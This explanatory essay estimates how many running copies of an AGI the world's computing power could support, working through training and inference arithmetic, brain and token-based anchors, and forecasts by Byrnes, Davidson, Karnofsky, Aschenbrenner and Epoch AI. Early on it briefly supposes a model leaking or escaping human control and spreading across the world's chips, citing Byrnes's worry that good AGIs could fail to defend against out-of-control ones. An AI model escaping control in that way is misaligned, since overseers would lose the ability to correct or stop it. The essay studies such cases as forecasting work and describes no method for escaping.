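# How many AGIs the world's computing power could run, and how the number changes when access is split between countries

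## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can independently do almost any cognitive work a human professional can. Such a system would be software, so whoever held it could run many copies at once. The AGI population is the number of copies that the available computing power ("compute") could run at once, given how much each copy needs.

The number of AGIs that can run would greatly affect how much the world changes. If each AGI needs a lot of computing power, Stewart Hunter and Taylor expect the world just after AGI arrives to look much as it did before. If each needs little, hundreds of millions of copies might run. They point out that a hundred million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would come close to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

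The two wrote their estimate over four weeks in 2024 as a project for an AI governance course at BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety. They assumed that the developer of the first AGI would have roughly as much compute as it had used for training, and estimated how many copies that compute could run. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied online that this assumption suits some situations, but that in many others the relevant number is how many AGIs there would be once most of the world's compute was running them. Examples include a model leaking onto the internet or escaping human control. Byrnes had already argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that even powerful, good AGIs would often fail to defend against bad ones.

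The two authors agreed that the larger number was worth knowing. They also thought it would be interesting to work out intermediate cases, such as access to a large part of China's compute, or of the compute in the United States and allied countries. They still thought that the developer's own compute might be all that matters for a substantial period. The length of that period depends on contracts, theft, competition and government control. The number of copies that could run at the end of it is mostly a matter of arithmetic, though several of the inputs are poorly known.

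### Training, inference and tokens

Estimates of the AGI population usually assume that the first AGI will resemble today's large language models, though Byrnes doubts this. A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for calculating with them. Training produces the parameters. The developer's chips run text and other data through the model, compare its predictions with what came next, and adjust the parameters slightly, repeating these steps for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model. A user or program supplies an input, and the chips calculate the output.

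The model processes and generates text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. For each token, the chips make one pass through the model, which takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters count. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because after the forward pass the chips also work backward through the model to compute how each parameter should change.

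A factor of three is not much. What makes training so much more expensive than running a copy is the number of tokens. Take an invented model with 500 billion active parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training data:

- Training takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^14 = 3 × 10^26 operations.
- Writing one token takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) = 10^12 operations.

The training run therefore used as much compute as generating 300 trillion tokens. One copy writing 100 tokens per second would take about 95,000 years to generate that many.

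The same calculation shows why a developer that has just finished training can run so many copies. If the training run lasted 100 days, the chips performed about 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second. A copy writing 100 tokens per second uses 10^14 operations per second, so the training chips could run about 350,000 copies if they were as efficient in inference as in training, which they often are not. The training-run method estimates the AGI population this way, assuming that only the compute used for the training run is available to run copies.

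Inference, or running a trained model, takes little compute per copy, but popular models serve so many users that the total is large. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates how much human work OpenAI's chips could match. Epoch AI, the research institute that published the estimate, put the share of OpenAI's compute used for inference at around 44%, with the rest going to training and experiments.

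### Units of compute

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers. FLOP measure an amount of calculation, such as the size of a training run. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measure the speed of calculation, such as the capacity of a chip, a data centre or a country's whole stock of chips.

World totals in FLOP/s run to more than twenty digits, so analysts often count in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts every other chip into H100e by dividing that chip's peak speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

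The database makes this comparison at 8-bit precision, which developers now use widely and at which an H100 runs about twice as fast as at 16-bit. The choice of precision rarely changes a count of chips, because most chips speed up by about the same factor at lower precision, but it does matter when converting H100e back into FLOP/s. The calculations here use the 16-bit figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per H100e and treat any gain from lower precision as part of how efficiently the chips run.

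H100e has a more serious weakness as a unit for this purpose. It compares theoretical arithmetic speed, but inference is often limited by memory or communication. To write a token, a chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory, and the rate at which it can do so (its memory bandwidth) may be too slow to keep its arithmetic units busy. Links between chips can also be a bottleneck. In November 2026 the institute released an Inference Performance Index that takes memory and communication into account. By that measure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A population estimate that scales with H100e would have missed much of that growth.

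### The formula

An instance is one running copy of a trained model, working on its own stream of tasks. The word refers to the stream of work and says nothing about how the operator arranges the hardware: a group of chips can hold the parameters once and serve many instances together. The number of instances that can run at one time is:

**AGI population = world compute × world share × fraction used for inference × efficiency in use ÷ compute per instance**

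The original estimate had only two terms, available compute and inference per AGI. Splitting available compute into four terms lets the estimate cover the cases that Byrnes and the two authors discussed, because a leak, an alliance or a blockade changes the world share but may not change the other terms.

Here is the formula with round numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Factor | Meaning | Example value | Running result |
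|---|---|---|---|
| World compute | Peak speed of all the world's AI chips | 20 million H100e | 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| World share | Part of it that the developer, country or group of countries can use | 50% | 1 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Fraction used for inference | Part that runs models, with the rest on training and experiments | 50% | 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| Efficiency in use | Calculation actually done, as a part of peak speed | 20% | 1 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
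| Compute per instance | 10^12 FLOP per token at 100 tokens per second | 10^14 FLOP/s | 10 million instances |

The hypothetical model described earlier, which could run 350,000 copies on its training chips, could run 10 million on half of the world's compute. Byrnes uses a cruder rule of thumb that gives a higher number. It divides all the world's compute, including home computers, by 10^14 FLOP/s, which is equivalent to setting the three middle factors to 100%. Applied only to the AI chips in the table, this rule would give 200 million copies.

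All of the values are plausible. World compute had passed 15 million H100e by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and it has grown since. The 50% share for inference is close to the 44% estimated for OpenAI. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's inference chips achieve 5% to 30% of their peak at 8-bit or 4-bit precision, and concluded that 480,000 H100e do about 10^25 FLOP of useful work in a day, which is an efficiency of about 24% relative to the 16-bit peak.

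World share measures the compute used, and ownership is a poor guide to use. Developers rent much of their compute from cloud companies, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. A country's share is even harder to determine, because a company based in one country can own chips located in a second and rent them to a customer in a third.

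Because the formula only multiplies and divides, an error in any term changes the answer by the same factor. For example, halving the world share halves the population. An error in the compute per instance can be much larger, since informed guesses about it differ by much more than a factor of two.

### Copies, human-equivalents and work

Ten million instances are not equivalent to ten million workers, partly because the number of instances depends on how fast the operator chooses to run them. The chips in the example produce a billion tokens per second in total. That could be 10 million instances at 100 tokens per second each or, if each token still took the same amount of chip time, 100 million at 10 tokens per second each. Both populations would produce the same amount of text.

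A human-equivalent is the amount of AI activity that does the work of one human professional. Counting in human-equivalents avoids the problem of speed but requires an estimate of how many tokens a person's working day is worth. Epoch AI estimated this in two ways. The first converts the speed of human thought, about 380 words per minute, into about 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day. The second uses software tasks collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so it would need between 800,000 and 8 million for a day's work.

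In the example, the chips and the model's speed are fixed, and each instance writes 8.64 million tokens in 24 hours. At 240,000 tokens per working day, each instance equals 36 people, and the 10 million instances equal 360 million. At 8 million tokens per working day, each instance equals slightly more than one person, and the total is about 11 million.

The institute combined both approaches to estimate about 7 million "digital workers" for OpenAI itself, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Denain and colleagues stress that even the middle figure holds only for the narrow set of tasks that the models could already do. It did not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 could not have completed with any amount of inference.

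The last quantity is the total work done, which an economist or a defence planner would want to know. It depends on the number of human-equivalents, how long they run, whether there are enough suitable tasks, and whether the ten-millionth worker adds as much as the first. A population estimate doesn't measure any of these. Below, "instances" always means running copies, and any figure for human-equivalents comes with the conversion used to calculate it.

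### How close the AI systems of late 2026 come to AGI

OpenAI has come closest to announcing that AGI exists. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of the GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 that it was not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun, though he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that Australian specialists disputed Brockman's statement.

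The test scores behind it are remarkable. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. But these are well-defined problems with answers that a computer can check, while AGI as defined here must do almost all of a professional's work without help.

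On that kind of work the results are weaker. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported trying six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own offices. None met the standard it sets for employees. This is one employer's judgement, but AI agents also fall short on a wider test, the Remote Labor Index, which gives them real freelance projects and asks human evaluators whether the results are at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in mid-2026 the best agent, running Claude Fable 5, passed on 15.8% of the projects. The best agent at the index's release had passed on 2.5%. The index includes a good deal of 3D design, architecture, video and audio, so it may understate what the models can do with text and code.

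By the definition used here, the public models of late 2026 are not yet AGI, though they are quickly getting closer. So although world compute can be estimated from existing chips, the formula also needs the compute per instance of a system that nobody has yet been able to measure.

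## How much compute one AGI instance would use

Since nobody has an AGI to measure, estimates of how much compute one would use commonly start from the computing power of the human brain, the speed of human thought, or the number of tokens that existing models use on tasks that take a person a known time. The highest of the resulting estimates is more than two hundred times the lowest.

### The human brain

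The best-known estimate of the compute needed to match the human brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, the peak speed of one H100. It comes from an investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that included interviews with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that this would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

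Carlsmith based his estimate mainly on the number of signals passing between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each neuron probably fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. So 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the whole brain would take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with 10^15 in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Carlsmith thought that learning would plausibly fit into the same range, and that the brain's other kinds of signalling are too slow or too imprecise to add much.

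The cross-checks are looser. One starts from an image-recognition network that needs about 10^9 operations per picture, or 10^10 per second at ten pictures a second, which is roughly the human rate. Scaling up from the small part of the visual cortex that might do the same job gives an estimate of 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Estimates based on networks that imitate the retina range from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. A rough upper limit comes from physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do about 7 × 10^21 ordinary operations per second. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a strict limit, because the brain need not work through ordinary operations.

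His figure is an amount of compute that should be enough, and the minimum could be much lower. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river, though someone might build a bridge with far fewer.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) starts from the same count of signals but arrives at a lower figure, 10^14 FLOP/s, which he considers a very conservative upper bound. He takes 10^14 synapses, because the higher figure seems to come from giving every neuron as many connections as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex have. He also allows only one operation per signal, because some of what a neuron does with its inputs looks like simple logic. Those two changes give 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He then argues that engineers who understood the brain's algorithm would have no reason to simulate neurons.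 A laptop can multiply two numbers orders of magnitude faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Byrnes guesses that avoiding this waste saves a factor of perhaps 100, but admits that he gives no justification for the number.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card in early 2023, does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes therefore gave a 75% probability that, after about three years of improvements to the method, a single gaming PC could run an AGI with the scientific ability of John von Neumann at human speed. At the time, the median estimate from 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a less demanding kind of AGI, 3,000 times Byrnes's figure.

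Byrnes's case is weaker on memory. He first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 GB of learned information, which would fit on the card. In 2024, after a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books, he raised this to 100 GB, which would not fit, but he kept his headline probabilities. A commenter on his post accepted the figure of 10^14 signals per second but pointed out that the signals are sparse, while a graphics card reaches its peak speed only when multiplying dense blocks of numbers. A card with the right peak speed might therefore run a brain-like algorithm much more slowly than a brain does.

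Byrnes is estimating the compute needed to run a brain-like algorithm that nobody has written, so little of this applies to language models. The compute a language model uses depends on its number of active parameters and how many tokens it needs, regardless of how the brain works.

### The speed of thought

The second anchor is the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI estimated at about 240,000 tokens per working day, or 8.4 per second. Epoch AI used thought rather than speech or writing because people think far more than they say or write.

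Converting tokens into compute requires guessing how many active parameters the model has. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion, which implies 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At the speed of human thought, it would use between 8 × 10^11 and 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Even the upper figure is 1/200 of Carlsmith's estimate for the brain.

This anchor's weakness is that it treats a GPT-5 token as equal in value to a token's worth of human thought. GPT-5's tokens are worth much less than that for some work and more for other work, such as translation, where GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a human translator would think while doing the job.

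### Tokens per task

The third anchor avoids that assumption because it is based on the tokens a model uses to complete tasks. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day's work, 3 to 33 times as many as the thinking-speed anchor gives.

Epoch AI used both token anchors in its study of OpenAI's "digital workers". It first made two estimates of how many tokens OpenAI's models produced per day, one from hardware and one from usage. For the hardware estimate, press reports suggested that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e, and the portion running models could do around 10^25 FLOP per day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day in September 2025. If the average message was 4,000 tokens long and OpenAI's business customers added another quarter,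 the total was about 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion tokens per day. For comparison, Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, a little over 30 trillion per day.

Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, and dividing it by the task figures gives 2.4 million to 24 million. Mixing the two anchors produced the study's median of 7 million.

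Epoch AI also made an estimate using the brain anchor of 10^15 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP per day, or about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, is enough for roughly 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but it is only about 70 times smaller. The 500 may be left over from an earlier version, since an abstract of the study gives the number of workers as "tens of millions".

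Even 70 overstates the disagreement, because those 100,000 brains would run 24 hours a day, while the digital workers would run for only eight. The table converts every anchor to an eight-hour working day. It uses 5.3 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which is 10^25 FLOP divided by 19 trillion tokens.

| Anchor | Compute for one working day | Workers on 10^25 FLOP per day |
|---|---|---|
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP | 350,000 |
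| METR tasks, 8 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP | 2.4 million |
| Brain at 10^14 FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP | 3.5 million |
| METR tasks, 800,000 tokens | 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP | 24 million |
| Thinking speed, 240,000 tokens | 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP | 80 million |

Using Byrnes's figure for the brain, the brain anchor falls within the range from METR's tasks. This may well be a coincidence, since the brain anchor is based on synapse counts and the range is based on observations of GPT-5 fixing software.

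### Why the anchors disagree

The brain anchor includes compute for functions that an office worker's job doesn't require, such as smell and balance, but Byrnes thinks that leaving out the irrelevant processing would reduce the estimate by a factor of only about 2. Most of the gap comes from the compute used per token. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s and thinks 8.4 tokens per second, it uses about 10^14 FLOP per token, some 220 times more than GPT-5's roughly 5 × 10^11.

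Three things could explain that factor. The brain estimate could be too high, as Byrnes believes. Each of GPT-5's tokens could accomplish less than a person's, and METR's tasks suggest that it does, by a factor of 3 to 33. Or the model could be more efficient than a brain at the things it does well. Existing data can't distinguish the first explanation from the third.

For an AGI that resembles a language model, the task anchor seems the best of the three because it is the only one based on work a model has done. It probably underestimates the compute an AGI would need, though, because it counts tokens from software tasks that GPT-5 was able to do. A system able to do the rest of a professional's work might be larger, think for longer, or both. This makes 8 million tokens per working day a more cautious estimate than 800,000, and the true number could be higher still. *AI energy forecasts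 may be missing large-scale inference*, which uses the same quantity to estimate future electricity demand, also describes it as poorly measured.

### What a finished task costs

Most of the newer evidence is in dollars instead of tokens. It can still help estimate the number of instances, because the price of running a model roughly follows the compute it uses, plus the seller's margin.

Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against the money spent on it. (A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.) At their most economical, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work they replaced. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human software engineer,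 and OpenAI's older o3 cost $350. Ord saw moderate evidence that the hourly cost was rising exponentially as models improved. If so, AGIs might at first be too expensive to run in large numbers. He also warned that the chart's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and probably too high.

*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, a 2026 analysis, uses METR's records of individual runs and reaches the opposite conclusion. When a model succeeded on tasks near its time horizon, the run typically cost about 3% of what a person would have cost, and this share did not rise from one model to the next. GPT-5's median cost for a successful one- to two-hour task was $1.29. Ord's numbers are much higher because he divides a budget large enough for the longest tasks in the set by the length of a much shorter task. The analysis estimates that this makes his numbers 9 to 64 times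 too high, depending on the model. Time horizons still doubled about every three months when the analysis excluded successes that cost more than 1/32 of the human price.

The second analysis seems more convincing on the trend because it looks at what runs cost. It also fits Epoch AI's range of 100,000 to a million tokens per hour of work reasonably well. At $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, $1.29 buys 129,000 tokens, close to the low end. The real count was probably somewhat higher, because a model also reads tokens, which cost less.

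But its main figures leave out failed runs, which also use chips. If a model succeeds half the time and its failures cost as much as its successes, each completed task costs twice as much as a successful run. Including failures made little difference for most of the models but noticeably raised the cost of OpenAI's early reasoning models.

The ratio of AI cost to human cost also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) describes a pattern in which agents do better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones, because agents' progress levels off sooner. That July, METR measured the budget at which people overtake agents on an open-ended problem, which was to speed up the training of a small language model using code that people had already heavily optimised. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that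 human experts needed roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each further 1% of speed. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run. The budget up to which an agent was at least as cost-effective as a person ranged from $0 to $3,300 across the models. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, but the result is far from 3%. Chips that can do the work of millions of people on well-defined software tasks may do the work of far fewer on this kind of research.

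### Longer reasoning and cheaper models

Developers have learned to get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, which increases the compute an instance uses because the model generates more tokens. They have also found ways to get the same answer with less compute.

The gains from longer reasoning can be large. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, much more than such tests usually allow. The limit rose from 64,000 tokens to 5 million for the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and from 1 million to 10 million for FrontierMath. Scores on both, and on several tests of programming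 and hacking, kept improving well beyond the usual limits. Gains on other benchmarks were weaker.

The newer models benefited most from large budgets, which let them solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues attribute most of the progress between generations to this, rather than to newer models needing fewer tokens for the same task. An AGI might therefore need a very large budget for the hardest parts of a professional's job. At GPT-5's estimated compute per token, 100 million tokens take about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, as much as a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would use in nearly two working days. This is an upper estimate, because the budgets include text that the model reads repeatedly, and a well-designed system can store and reuse most of the work of processing it.

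*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use...* separates using more compute to reason about the same task from using more compute because the task is longer. If the number of tokens and the hours a human would need both double, the compute per hour of human-equivalent work stays the same. It rises only when tokens grow faster than hours. The post's guess is that, where answers are easy to check, developers may be able to keep doubling a model's time horizon by using eight times as much compute each time. Each doubling would then quadruple the compute per hour of human-equivalent work.

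However, running a model of a given ability gets cheaper quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 for running three benchmarks, covering science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering. For the models with the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

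Not all of that fall in price would raise the number of instances. Part of it comes from cheaper chips, which the formula already counts as growth in world compute, and part comes from competition, which cuts sellers' margins without saving compute. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects by looking only at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because anyone can host them, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. They found that better algorithms gave an improvement of about a factor of 3 per year, which is the rate to use in the formula. If this rate applied to an AGI, the same chips could run about nine times as many equally capable instances after two years.

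Rates vary widely around this average. On the science questions, the price of the highest level of performance fell 31-fold per year, while that of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Prices seem to fall fastest for new abilities, which would matter a good deal for a newly developed AGI.

Over the same period, the price of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold per year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. If margins held steady, the compute used to run them must have risen even faster, since computing power got cheaper every year.

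The first AGI will by definition be at the frontier, and is likely to need a lot of compute to run. The compute needed for the same ability should then fall quickly, so the number of instances that a given set of chips can run depends on how much time has passed since the first AGI. If the model leaks or rivals reproduce it a year later, the copies that spread across the world's chips could need a third of the compute that the first ones did, or less.

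### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

Even for a single model on fixed hardware, the compute an instance uses depends on how fast the operator chooses to run it. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. As an example, Dean considers how the leading company would run its AI researchers.

The chips that serve a model first process the input, many tokens at once, and then write the output one token at a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models both stages to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce. Dean's example covers only the writing stage, where memory bandwidth usually limits speed. A chip can read the model's parameters once and use them to write the next token for a whole batch of copies. It must also read each copy's cache, which stores intermediate results for the text that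 copy has handled so far. In a bigger batch, more copies share each reading of the parameters, but every copy waits longer while the chip reads all the caches.

Dean imagines 1,000 specialised chips of a kind the leading company might build by 2027. Each has the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s, 17.8 terabytes (TB) of memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB per second. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 TB at 4-bit precision.

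To run as many copies as possible, the operator puts a full set of parameters on every chip and uses 11 TB of each chip's memory for caches, which is enough for 440 copies at 25 GB each. To generate one token for every copy, the chip reads 5 TB of parameters and 11 TB of caches. It reads 720 TB per second, so each copy generates 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second. To make each copy faster, the operator instead spreads one set of parameters over ten chips and runs only ten copies on them. Together the ten chips read 7,200 TB per second and need to read only about 5.3 TB to generate one token for every copy, so each copy generates about 1,350 tokens per second.

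| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per set of parameters | 1 | 10 |
| Copies sharing each set | 440 | 10 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Total tokens per second | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |
| Compute per copy | 0.23 H100e | 100 H100e |

There are 440,000 slow copies and 1,000 fast ones, but each fast copy works 30 times as fast, so the fast copies' total output is about 15 times lower. Counting copies alone therefore exaggerates the difference. If a person's working day is equivalent to 240,000 tokens, the slow copies do the work of about 7 million people and the fast ones do the work of about 490,000.

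An operator might still prefer the fast copies. If a model had to write a million tokens one after another to finish a job, a slow copy would take more than six hours and a fast one about 12 minutes. In research, where each step depends on the one before, that speed could justify a large loss of total output. Current systems fall between the two. *METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes AI agents as typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Dean also expected the company to compromise, running about 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second on roughly 4,000 of the chips in early 2027.

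The slow case is probably too optimistic, because Dean's calculation accounts for memory but not arithmetic. A model with 10 trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per token, so 19.8 million tokens per second would take 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The 1,000 chips have a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and perhaps four times that at 4-bit, so they would have to run constantly at their theoretical maximum. At a more realistic 30% of the 4-bit peak, they would produce about 6 million tokens per second, which is still more than four times the output of the fast case. The figure of 440 copies per chip also relies on compressing the caches. Dean assumes 20,000 tokens of text per copy, 250 layers and a hidden dimension of 50,000. Stored in full at 4-bit precision, such a cache would take 250 gigabytes, ten times the space the example allows. AGIs that had to process much longer documents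 would need larger caches, so fewer copies would fit on each chip.

### Why a developer might run fewer than it could

Dean forecasts that in late 2027 the leading company will use only 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, because they need to test their ideas and AI experiments take a lot of compute. If the company moved chips from experiments to running more researchers, it would have more ideas but less capacity to test them, so each extra copy would add less. Dean expects 35% of the compute to go to experiments, 22% to generating training data, 20% to training runs, 13% to serving customers and 4% to monitoring the AI systems. He calls this breakdown a best guess.

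Inference takes 45% of the company's compute in total, which includes generating data, serving customers and monitoring as well as the 6% for AI researchers. Epoch AI estimated a similar share, 44%, for OpenAI in 2025. The low figure for researchers also depends on the work being AI research, which needs compute for experiments. An AGI that drafts contracts or keeps accounts needs no experiments, so a company that sold this kind of work would have good reason to use a much larger share of its chips to run the AGI.

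## How many instances one developer's compute could run

Most published forecasts of the AGI population use the training-run method (counting only the compute that trained the model) or a similar one. This makes the training-run method a natural baseline to compare with cases where a model runs on much more of the world's compute.

### From a training run to a number of copies

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked through the usual example in 2023. He assumed that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and 115 days.

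- 115 days is about 10^7 seconds, so the training chips did about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
- GPT-4 needs about 10^12 FLOP per token, so those chips could write 3 million tokens per second.
- At 10 tokens per second each, that is 300,000 copies.

Davidson chose 10 tokens as a generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. In an interview he said 10 words instead, which is about 13 tokens and would give 225,000 copies.

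OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so Davidson inferred it from Chinchilla scaling, a rule that developers get the most from their training compute by using about 20 tokens of data per parameter. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. For 3 × 10^25 FLOP, N is 500 billion. (Stewart Hunter and Taylor's version of the calculation has a 2 in place of the 6, but Davidson's answer matches the 6.) According to leaked details, GPT-4 used about 280 billion parameters per token and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. Those figures would give 390,000 copies, so Davidson's guess was a good one.

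The two numbers are close because the size of the model cancels out. Training takes three times as many operations per token as writing does, whatever the size, so:

**copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (seconds of training × tokens per second per copy)**

The number of copies a developer can run on its training chips grows with each new model because developers usually increase the training data along with the model's size. If a developer made its model ten times larger but trained it on the same data in the same time, it would need ten times as many chips for training, but each copy would also need ten times as much compute to run, so the number of copies would stay the same. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times GPT-4's parameters and ten times its data, and that GPT-6 would increase both tenfold again. Each training run would take 100 times as much compute as the last, while generating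 each token would take only ten times as much. The training chips could then run 3 million copies of GPT-5 or 30 million of GPT-6.

In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper describe the result as a possible 100,000-fold increase in the workforce of a lab whose AI could fully replace its employees. For a lab of 300 people, that is also 30 million workers.

In another report, Davidson gives a far larger number, 3 trillion copies. He assumed that each copy uses 10^16 FLOP/s and that developers devote 10^36 FLOP in a year to copies doing AI research. The arithmetic is correct, but in his example the world's computers do 10^37 FLOP in a year, about 20 million times what all the AI chips of January 2026 could do.

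### Other forecasts, from 2022 to 2024

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had made a similar estimate in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes. He adapted his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute human-level AI would take. Karnofsky assumed 10^30 FLOP for training and 10^14 FLOP/s for each copy. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. Faster training needs more chips, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. It would be about 300 million if training took a year and 1.2 billion if it took 100 days.

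The result is so large mainly because the training run, which Karnofsky placed around 2036, is tens of thousands of times the size of GPT-4's. His figure for the compute needed to run each copy was a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, but he noted that using her central assumptions throughout would have given even more copies.

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, by the pseudonymous devrandom (2024), estimates how many copies of a model could run on the cluster that trained it. A compute overhang exists if there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when someone develops the software. Meta had trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a cluster of about 24,000 chips. An H100 running that model writes about 2,000 tokens per second, so the cluster could write about 48 million tokens per second. The post's figure of 1.6 million copies requires each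 copy to write 30 tokens per second. Elsewhere the post assumes 40, which gives 1.2 million copies, and a reader pointed out the inconsistency.

Either way, the number is high because the cluster was much bigger than training this model required. At the rate used in the example, the 24,000 chips could have finished the training in 11 days. Meta was also training a 400-billion-parameter model at the time. If speed falls in proportion to size, the cluster could run only about 210,000 copies of that model at 40 tokens per second.

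By the formula above, a developer could run far fewer copies of an AGI that needed much less training data than Llama 3. devrandom thought such an AGI unlikely, because children also learn from a lot of data. A child who takes in 10 million bits per second, mostly through the eyes, receives 6 × 10^15 bits in 20 years, about 25 times the size of Llama 3's training data.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave a larger estimate in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AGI by 2027 and thought that developers could then run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon at more than ten times human speed. He counted the chips that developers would have for inference and assumed that the best models would cost about the same per token as they improved. GPT-4 by then cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release, which suggested that better algorithms were offsetting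 the growth in model size. He also assumed that people think at 100 tokens per minute. Epoch AI later used a rate five times as high, which would reduce his estimate to 20 million.

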